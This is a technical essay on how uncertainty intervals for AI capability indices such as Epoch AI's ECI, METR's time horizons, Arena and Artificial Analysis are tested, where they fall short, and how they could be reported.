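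### Predicting scores

An analyst can use real scores to test the assumptions built into a simulation. The analyst hides some scores in the table, fits the statistical model to the rest and checks how often the hidden scores fall inside their predicted ranges. Hiding scores at random tests how well the fit fills gaps in the table. It is a harder test, and closer to how people use the index, to hide all of the newest models' scores on a benchmark.

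This test is weak because the width of a predicted score range comes mostly from noise in the score itself. Suppose a model's capability estimate has a true standard error of 2 points but the fit gives 1, and benchmark noise is 10 percentage points. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, 90% predicted ranges would still contain about 88% of mid-range scores, compared with 80% on ARC-AGI. A test on benchmarks with shallow slopes could therefore miss capability intervals that are half as wide as they should be.

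The *probability integral transform* (PIT) uses more of the information in each prediction. It is the predicted probability of a score at or below the one observed, so a score at the median of its predicted distribution has a PIT of 0.5. If the predictions are calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0.5 mean the predicted ranges are too wide, and too many near both 0 and 1 mean they are too narrow.

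The check on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis index shows a hump, and its developers conclude that their predictive intervals are wider than they need to be. The hump may be partly an artefact. The developers describe applying the check to the final fit and do not mention leaving each score out. A score used to fit the model pulls its own prediction towards itself, which produces a hump even when the model is correct. In a linear approximation, with as many parameters per score as in Ho and colleagues' fit, 90% predictive intervals would contain about 95% of the scores used to fit them. If each score accounted for half of its own prediction, which is possible with four abilities and about six scores per test-taker, they would contain over 99%. Repeating the check on left-out scores would show how much of the hump is an artefact. Whatever the result, the check only tests the intervals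 for scores, so the intervals for abilities could still be too narrow.

### Old intervals and newer estimates

Another test is to compare published intervals with later estimates of the same models. The table shows Epoch AI's scores from data up to December 2025 and its scores from 1 September 2026, with 90% intervals in brackets. Both sets predate the Bayesian method.

| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 | Revision | Revision expected from the widths (one standard deviation) |
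|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 (149.0–157.0) | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | +1.3 | 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 144.9 (142.2–146.6) | 146.4 (144.2–147.9) | +1.5 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 (141.4–146.7) | 146.5 (144.8–147.7) | +1.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 (136.0–142.2) | 143.0 (140.0–144.5) | +2.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 137.4 (131.6–139.2) | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) | +0.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.3 (139.5–152.5) | 143.8 (140.5–157.8) | −1.5 | Not defined |

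Apart from the reference models, 56 models that scored above 130 in December can be matched to a September score. For 55 of them, or 98%, the September score lies inside the December interval. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5.

It would be wrong to conclude that the December intervals were too wide because 98% is more than 90%. The September score is not the true capability. It comes largely from the same data, so any error in those data affects both scores. If a new estimate uses all the old data plus some more, and uses them efficiently, then

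variance of the revision ≈ old variance − new variance

The last column of the table shows the results of this formula. The median interval among the 56 models narrowed from 6.8 to 4.5 points. With that much narrowing, correct 90% intervals should contain about 97% of the later estimates, so the observed 98% is unsurprising.

The size of the revisions is more informative. The formula implies a typical revision of about 1.5 points, but the actual root mean square is 0.8. Either the December intervals were too wide, or they narrowed for reasons other than new scores. The second explanation is plausible because the December fit, unlike the later one, included models from before 2023, some with only three scores. Epoch AI found that this difference barely changed the ranking (the largest move was Claude 3 Haiku's, from 97th to 102nd place), but it did not report the effect on interval widths.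 The formula gives no value for Qwen3-Max because its interval widened.

The 56 revisions are also far from independent. Of the 35 models that scored between 130 and 143 in December, 34 moved up. A shared cause, such as a change in the raw capability of a reference model, would produce this pattern, so the comparison provides much less evidence than 56 independent revisions would.

The effects of new data and a new method are easy to separate if the index's publisher keeps old tables. Fitting one table with both methods isolates the effect of the method, and fitting two tables with one method isolates the effect of the data. According to Bogaart and colleagues, scores moved by about 1 point on average when Epoch AI adopted the Bayesian model. Scores for the 56 models moved by an average of 0.6 points between December and September. The two groups of models differ, but for models already in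 the table, the choice of method seems to matter at least as much as eight months of new results. Scores for new models are less stable. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 164 in September to 166 in October, before the method changed.

A comparison like this can show that intervals are too narrow if later estimates keep falling outside them. Later estimates that fall inside don't show that the intervals are wide enough, because an error shared by both tables never appears as a revision.

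### When two solutions fit equally well

All of these tests assume that the fit has found every plausible set of parameters. The four-axis index is a good example of what can happen otherwise. It gives each test-taker m four abilities θ and each benchmark b four positive weights λ, a difficulty d and a fixed guessing floor c:

expected score = c_b + (1 − c_b)·σ(λ_b1·θ_m1 + λ_b2·θ_m2 + λ_b3·θ_m3 + λ_b4·θ_m4 − d_b)

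The researchers named the four axes Fluid Intelligence (abstract puzzles), Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, Agentic Capabilities (long tasks), and Legacy QA (older question-answering benchmarks). The test-takers include nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts.

With only 6% of the table filled, repeated runs consistently produced these axes only under both ordering assumptions described earlier, one for human groups and one for model families. With the human ordering alone, the runs split between two sets of axes. When the model had three axes, the runs split even under both assumptions.

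The four abilities predict left-out scores much better than one does. The final version beat a one-dimensional fit by about 1,000 (standard error 33) on a standard measure of prediction, the log of the probability density given to each left-out score, summed over those scores. If the table had 2,000 scores, that would be 0.5 per score, roughly the gain from making typical prediction errors 40% smaller. The ordering assumptions contributed 107 (standard error 18). This is strong evidence that the scores reflect more than one skill, but it probably overstates the problem for the ECI because the comparison included human test-takers. Most of them score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite, and a single axis can't fit both patterns.

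Even the final version had two solutions, with six of ten runs ending in one and four in the other. Both had the same axes and fitted the scores equally well, but the second placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 1.6 units higher on Legacy QA. For comparison, a model generally needed a posterior standard deviation below 0.33 to be included in the forecasts. Eighteen older or small AI models also moved between the two solutions, but frontier models did not.

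The two solutions fit equally well but lead to different conclusions. In the first, AI models have probably passed average humans on Fluid Intelligence and will overtake committees of experts on Agentic Capabilities by mid-2027. In the second, they are still below average humans on Fluid Intelligence and are about to overtake every human group on Agentic Capabilities. The headline intervals come from the six runs that agree, and the other four are reported in an appendix, so someone who reads only the headline intervals would have no reason to suspect that a second solution exists.

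Pooling all ten runs would not fully solve this, because how often runs end in each solution depends partly on where they start. If six of the ten runs reach one solution, that doesn't mean it has a 60% probability of being correct. It would be better to show both solutions side by side and collect data that would distinguish them. On Agentic Capabilities, the human positions are based on only a few measurements.

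The usual convergence check, R̂, can reveal a second solution only if at least one chain ends in it and another does not. If each chain has a 40% chance of ending in the second solution, all four chains in a run will end in the same solution about 16% of the time. If the chance is 10%, this will happen about 66% of the time. Epoch AI runs four chains. Its model has one ability and only positive slopes, so it can be rearranged in far fewer ways, but a few runs with many scattered starting points would be an easy precaution.

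### Errors outside the statistical model

Some errors are outside the statistical model altogether, so a fit can pass every test above and still give intervals that are too narrow.

Selective reporting is one of them. Suppose a developer tests a model on eight benchmarks and publishes the four scores that most exceed expectations. With noise of 10 percentage points, the published scores are on average 7 points too high. On mid-range benchmarks with a slope of 0.13, that raises the capability estimate by about 2.2 ECI points. The nominal 90% interval would be about 5 ECI points wide and contain the true capability only about 60% of the time. If all developers did this to the same extent, most of the effect would go into lower estimates of benchmark difficulty, so the bias does harm mainly when developers differ in how selectively they report. Epoch AI's own runs and the independent leaderboards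 it uses reduce this bias but don't remove it.

Developers can also train on test questions or tune their models to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively, so the gap between open and proprietary models may be larger than it appears on the index. An extra 5 percentage points on every mid-range benchmark would raise a model's score by about 1.5 ECI points, or about six weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave the score inflated.

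Missing scores are harmless when the fit already accounts for why they are missing. If evaluators skip an easy benchmark because a model is too capable for it, the model's estimated capability explains the missing score. Scores missing because of a particular weakness are a problem. For example, a text-only model might perform at a level of 150 on text but would perform at 140 on images. It would score about 150 with no image results, but about 148 if a fifth of its scores came from image benchmarks and all its scores were equally informative. Missing data also undermine the four-axis index's finding that humans lead on Legacy QA, because recent frontier models have no scores on the most typical Legacy QA benchmarks.

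A similar ambiguity arises even in a complete table when models differ in more than one skill. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation in scores. The first resembled general capability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. If models differ in both, a single score averages their skills with weights that depend on which benchmarks each model took. Two models with identical skills can then get different scores, and an interval that assumes one skill does not account for this difference.

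Clustering also makes the simple standard error too small within individual benchmarks. Answers to questions about the same passage of text tend to be right or wrong together, so the formula from the simulated tables applies. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the true standard error is 1.9 times the simple one. Evan Miller of Anthropic reported in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks.

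A prompt is an even larger cluster, because all the questions usually share one. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the prompt format alone could move the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. That is an extreme case from an older, small model, but even if prompts shift a score with a standard deviation of only 3 points, a simple 90% interval from 1,000 questions covers the true score only about 56% of the time. The ECI partly accounts for prompt effects because it estimates each benchmark's noise from the scatter of whole scores, which includes them. It would still underestimate an effect that persists across benchmarks, such as a model doing badly with one evaluator's standard prompt.

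### Showing choices as a spread

When a choice is reasonable but debatable, analysts can repeat the analysis under each option. Ho and colleagues did this for several results. Their trend slope hardly changed when they used random subsets of benchmarks, but fell by about a quarter when they added earlier models. Changing the minimum number of scores per model also made little difference.

They also checked the scale against an outside measure, METR's time horizon. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variance. Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. This supports the scale as a measure of general capability, but it does not test the width of any interval.

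Choices mattered most for Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. The estimate depends on k, which measures how much capability rises with the logarithm of training compute. They estimated k within families of models trained in the same way, then used it to convert the remaining improvement over time into a reduction in compute. The table shows the factor by which the compute needed falls in a year, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Distilled" models are trained on the outputs of larger ones.

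| Family used for k | Frontier in capability, no distilled models | Frontier in algorithms, no distilled models | Frontier in capability, distilled models included | Frontier in algorithms, distilled models included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5 (2–10) | 8 (6–10) | 5 (3–10) | 9 (5–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 4 (1–10) | 4 (3–6) | 3 (2–7) | 4 (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 (7–50) | 30 (20–40) | 20 (8–40) | 30 (20–40) |
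| Qwen 2.5 | – | – | 8 (4–20) | 10 (9–20) |

The 14 estimates run from 3 to 30, with a median of 8. Including distilled models makes little difference, but the choice of model family changes the estimate severalfold. Some of the intervals, such as 3–6 and 20–40, do not overlap. Each interval covers uncertainty in the improvement over time but treats k as known, so it leaves out the largest source of error. Ho and colleagues distrust the results from LLaMA 3.1 but kept them because they had no strong reason to drop them. That was the right decision, because this kind of exercise loses its value if analysts remove the specifications they dislike.

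The same approach would work for the ECI. Epoch AI could run 24 fits, one for each combination of three clipping limits, developers' own scores included or excluded, near-duplicate benchmarks entered separately or merged, and the best or standard setting for each model. It could then plot the results as a *specification curve*, a chart proposed by Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson. The chart arranges the estimates in order of size, each with its interval, and marks the choices that produced each estimate below it. This would show whether a model's high scores all come from fits that include its developer's own results.

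The spread of results across specifications is not a confidence interval, because nobody drew the specifications at random. Adding ten minor variants of one choice would make the results look more stable without adding any evidence. Likewise, if model A is ahead of model B in 20 of the 24 fits, it does not follow that A has an 83% probability of being more capable. The useful information is which choices reverse the order and whether there are good reasons to prefer them.

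## Which published indices report intervals, and why others omit them

Most of the well-known AI capability indices in late 2026 report uncertainty intervals, including those from Epoch AI, METR and Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Artificial Analysis publishes its main index without them. The common criticism that AI capability scores come without any measure of uncertainty would therefore be unfair to most of these indices. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post that quotes the statistician, makes this criticism of AI companies' own evaluations.

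| Index | Type of scale | Interval | Errors it covers | Errors it leaves out | Where readers see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | Linked capability scale | 90% credible interval | Chance deviations in scores; errors in difficulties, slopes and reference models | Strengths shared by related benchmarks; selective reporting | With the index and in data tables, but rarely in headlines |
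| Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | Weighted average | None beside the scores | – | – | – |
| Arena leaderboard | Pairwise rating | 95% confidence interval and a range of ranks | Chance in the votes | Who votes and what they ask | Beside each score |
| Time horizon (METR) | Scale tied to human task time | 95% confidence interval | Choice of tasks; randomness between attempts | Errors in human task times; shape of the fitted curve | With the main estimates |

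A 95% interval is about a fifth wider than a 90% interval from the same data, so readers can't directly compare widths across rows. The government work described earlier, from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute, offers methods for estimating uncertainty rather than a regularly updated index.

### Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis

Epoch AI usually gives single numbers in its headlines. It summarises the recent trend as 14 points per year for reasoning models and 6 for others, and gives bounds only for individual models in the data table. It announces a 90% acceleration in April 2024, although its 90% interval for that figure runs from 30% to 210%.

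Omitting the interval matters less for some claims than for others. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The length of that lead is uncertain because Claude 3 Opus, which ended it, scored only 0.3 points more. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the probability that Claude 3 Opus was better is barely above 50%. But if it wasn't better, GPT-4 led for even longer, and its lead would still be longer than any since.

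Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes its index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 57, 55, 55, 52 and 43, depending on how much reasoning effort the user selects, and gives no interval for any of these scores.

Artificial Analysis shows 95% intervals for its image and video leaderboards. It also computes them for GDPval-AA, a rating based on pairwise comparisons of office work. For GDPval-AA it uses a "sandwich estimator", a formula that stays valid even if some assumptions about the noise are wrong.

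### Arena and METR

LMArena (now Arena) published the code behind its leaderboard as *Arena-Rank*. Its example, which uses votes released in July 2025, rates Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1124, plus or minus 6.5 points. On Arena's scale, 6.5 points correspond to about 1 percentage point in the share of votes won against an equal opponent. The interval accounts for chance variation in the votes, but not for any differences between Arena's voters and other users, or between the questions the two groups ask. More votes from the same people would narrow the interval without making the sample more representative.

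Since January 2026, Arena has also given each model a *rank spread*. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above its lower end. In the July 2025 example, OpenAI's o3 ranks fourth, but its spread among the ten listed models runs from second to ninth.

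Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which hides some clear differences. In the same example, Grok 4 leads an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick by 26 points, about three standard errors, and their intervals don't overlap. Arena still treats them as tied because their rank spreads, second to eighth and fourth to tenth, overlap. The spreads are this wide because several models between the two have intervals that overlap with both.

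METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to each model's success rate on about 230 tasks and finding the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Its intervals come from a bootstrap that draws families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task (METR, 2026). Drawing at all three levels probably makes the intervals somewhat too wide for the errors they cover. Resampling runs within questions had the same effect in Indeed's simulations.

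METR's intervals also leave out errors in the human task times, which makes them too narrow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widens them by 14%. Systematic errors matter more, because the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by about as much as people typically differ from each other. The estimated doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

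The shape of the fitted curve is another source of error. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate would have fallen to 9 hours, even though the model would have done better. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and push its midpoint towards longer tasks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR says reasonable alternatives to its curve generally give results within its intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this is only mildly reassuring.

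METR bootstraps each model separately, so its refits can't be paired to compare two models. Drawing the same tasks for every model in each refit would fix this with almost no extra work.

### Error bars in AI evaluation more broadly

Benchmark papers report uncertainty less often than these indices do. *Measuring what Matters* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. *BetterBench* (Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks and found that most did not report statistical significance.

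Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also from 2024, gives evaluators a practical procedure that combines standard errors adjusted for clustered questions with question-by-question comparisons. Miller also advised evaluators to work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs.

Practice has improved since then, though unevenly. In March 2025, *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* still found that AI companies' system cards generally lacked intervals. By April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview included 95% ranges for its internal capability index. Miller's procedure handles one benchmark at a time, whereas Anthropic's ranges and the ECI's intervals also reflect uncertainty from combining benchmarks.

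### Why publishers leave intervals out

Technical difficulty is a weak explanation for omitting intervals. A least-squares fit returns only point estimates, but bootstrapping can add intervals, and 500 refits of a few seconds each take less than an hour. METR runs about 300,000 curve fits to reproduce its analysis, mostly for the intervals. Arena replaced its bootstrap with a formula, one of several changes that made its code over 30 times faster. Intervals for a weighted average are even easier to compute, because the variance formula for a benchmark score applies to each pass-or-fail evaluation in the average.

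Missing data are a bigger reason that indices omit intervals. When a developer publishes only a percentage, nobody else can tell how much the score varied between runs or whether the errors were clustered. Epoch AI shows standard errors for the benchmarks it runs itself but says it has less detailed insight into external results. Without those details, it is hard to put error bars on single scores, but a linked scale can still have intervals because its noise can be estimated from how far scores scatter around their expected values. Artificial Analysis runs its own evaluations, so this limitation doesn't apply to it.

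Reruns take a lot of time and compute, especially for long tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. But an interval for performance on new questions doesn't require reruns. On a pass-or-fail test with N independent questions, a single run with a score of p gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N).

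Cost is a better explanation for why some intervals are wide than for why some indices omit them. Halving the width of METR's intervals would take roughly four times as many tasks. That means adding about 700, and people would have to complete many of them under timed conditions.

There is also real disagreement about what an interval should mean. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, replying to Gelman, gave the example of a test with 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 samples per question and 1 trained model. Suppose the model scores 70%:

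- Treating all 1,500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points.
- Treating the 150 questions as the sample gives up to 3.7 points.
- Treating the topics as the sample gives 5.8 points if accuracy varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10.
- One trained model provides no information about how much the score would change if OpenAI trained the model again.

This is a good reason to state which repetition an interval refers to, but a poor one for omitting the interval. Sanders mainly blamed bad convention, laziness and the attempt to write for a worldwide audience, and added that OpenAI does measure error bars internally. His remark is only one employee's comment on a blog, but it is first-hand and suggests that some of the missing intervals already exist.

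Readers also want a clear ranking. Arena's change in January 2026 fits this explanation, since every model now has a unique rank and ties appear only in the separate rank spread. Arena kept its intervals, so a publisher can offer a simple order without hiding the uncertainty.

Finally, publishers may omit an interval because a wide one can make a headline look weak. Epoch AI may leave intervals out of its headlines for this reason, or simply to keep them short. METR, by contrast, gave a wide interval in a note on the limitations of its time horizon measure (METR, 2026). It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and added that "we mean those error bars".

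Readers can still draw conclusions from estimates with such intervals. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally but still concluded that her January forecasts had been much too conservative.

Most indices that omit intervals therefore seem to do so out of convention and to keep their message simple. None of the technical reasons for omitting them is convincing in the case of Artificial Analysis.

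### When a narrow interval misleads

An interval that covers only part of the uncertainty may be worse than none, because readers will probably take a small error bar as the total uncertainty. Without an error bar, they may assume that the score is rough.

In 2025, Artificial Analysis put the 95% interval for its whole index at less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats of some models. To roughly estimate what such an interval leaves out for the current version, suppose a model succeeds half the time on every evaluation, and the variance between questions is three times the run-to-run variance, as it was for Zhou and colleagues' median model. This calculation excludes AA-Briefcase, which enters the index as a pairwise rating.

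| What changes | 95% interval for the index |
|---|---|
| New runs of the same questions | ±0.8 points |
| New questions of the same kind, with new runs | ±2.7 points |

The second interval is more than three times as wide because four small evaluations, with 40, 66, 70 and 132 tasks, account for half of the index's weight. Comparisons between two models are more precise than a reader would expect from ±2.7, because both models attempt the same tasks.

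Neither interval includes the uncertainty from using language models to grade some of the answers. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of these graders in an August update, most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's score rose by 2.7 points.

Interval widths can also affect other indices that use the scores. Vyas publishes a composite index that gives the ECI a weight of 30% × (1 − interval width/range of ECI scores). If the scores span 30 points, a model with an interval 6 points wide gets an ECI weight of 24%. GPT-5 would get the full 30%, but only because it is a reference model and its interval therefore has zero width.

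The objection is right about narrow intervals without labels, but it doesn't justify leaving intervals out. A publisher that can calculate the narrow interval can usually calculate the wider one for new questions, because both use the same results. Any known sources of uncertainty that an interval leaves out should be stated next to it. For example, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis, warns that its credible intervals are too narrow because it treats human task times as known.

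### A reporting format

A headline has room for a short interval. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5's score could appear as "162 (159–166)", with "90% interval" in the caption. The index page and its data files should contain the remaining details about uncertainty.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Interval | Its level and method, such as "90% credible interval from 4,000 posterior draws" |
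| Errors covered | Whether the interval allows for new runs, new questions or new benchmarks, and which known errors it leaves out |
| Reference models | Their names and fixed scores, with a note that their errors widen the other models' intervals |
| Informative scores | The number of each model's scores between 10% and 90%, and how many of them came from its developer |
| Comparisons | The probability that each frontier model is more capable than each of its closest rivals |
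| Draws | A file with every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope in each posterior draw or refit |
| Version | The date of the data, the list of benchmarks and an archive of earlier score tables |

The file of draws is the most useful item because readers can calculate most of the others from it. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.9 points more than Claude Opus 5 in the September data. Based on the published intervals, the probability that Fable 5 was more capable is 63% if the errors are independent and 70% if their correlation is 0.6. With the draws, readers could estimate this probability by counting how often Fable 5 had the higher capability. A file with 4,000 draws for each of 200 models would contain 800,000 numbers and take up a few megabytes.

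Publishers of other kinds of index can release the equivalent data. Arena has published a set of votes that anyone can use to refit its scores, and METR's public data made several of the reanalyses above possible. ErnestScribbler still had to ask METR for more detail on the human task times, which are the largest gap in METR's intervals.

Scores need dates because they change with the data and the method. An Epoch AI page based on 147 models and 39 benchmarks lists o3 at 144 with high reasoning effort. Epoch's later frontier data put o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5 that excludes the older score. Different effort settings may explain part of the gap, but a reader can't tell without a version label.

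Artificial Analysis handles this better. It has published nine numbered versions of its index in 2026, each with its months of use and a list of changes. But a model's score still depends partly on when the model was added. Raschka points out that Artificial Analysis freezes the AA-Briefcase rating it uses in the index at that point, while the rating on the AA-Briefcase page can still change. An error of 100 points in the frozen rating shifts the index score by 0.75 points, and better data won't correct it until the company updates the frozen value.
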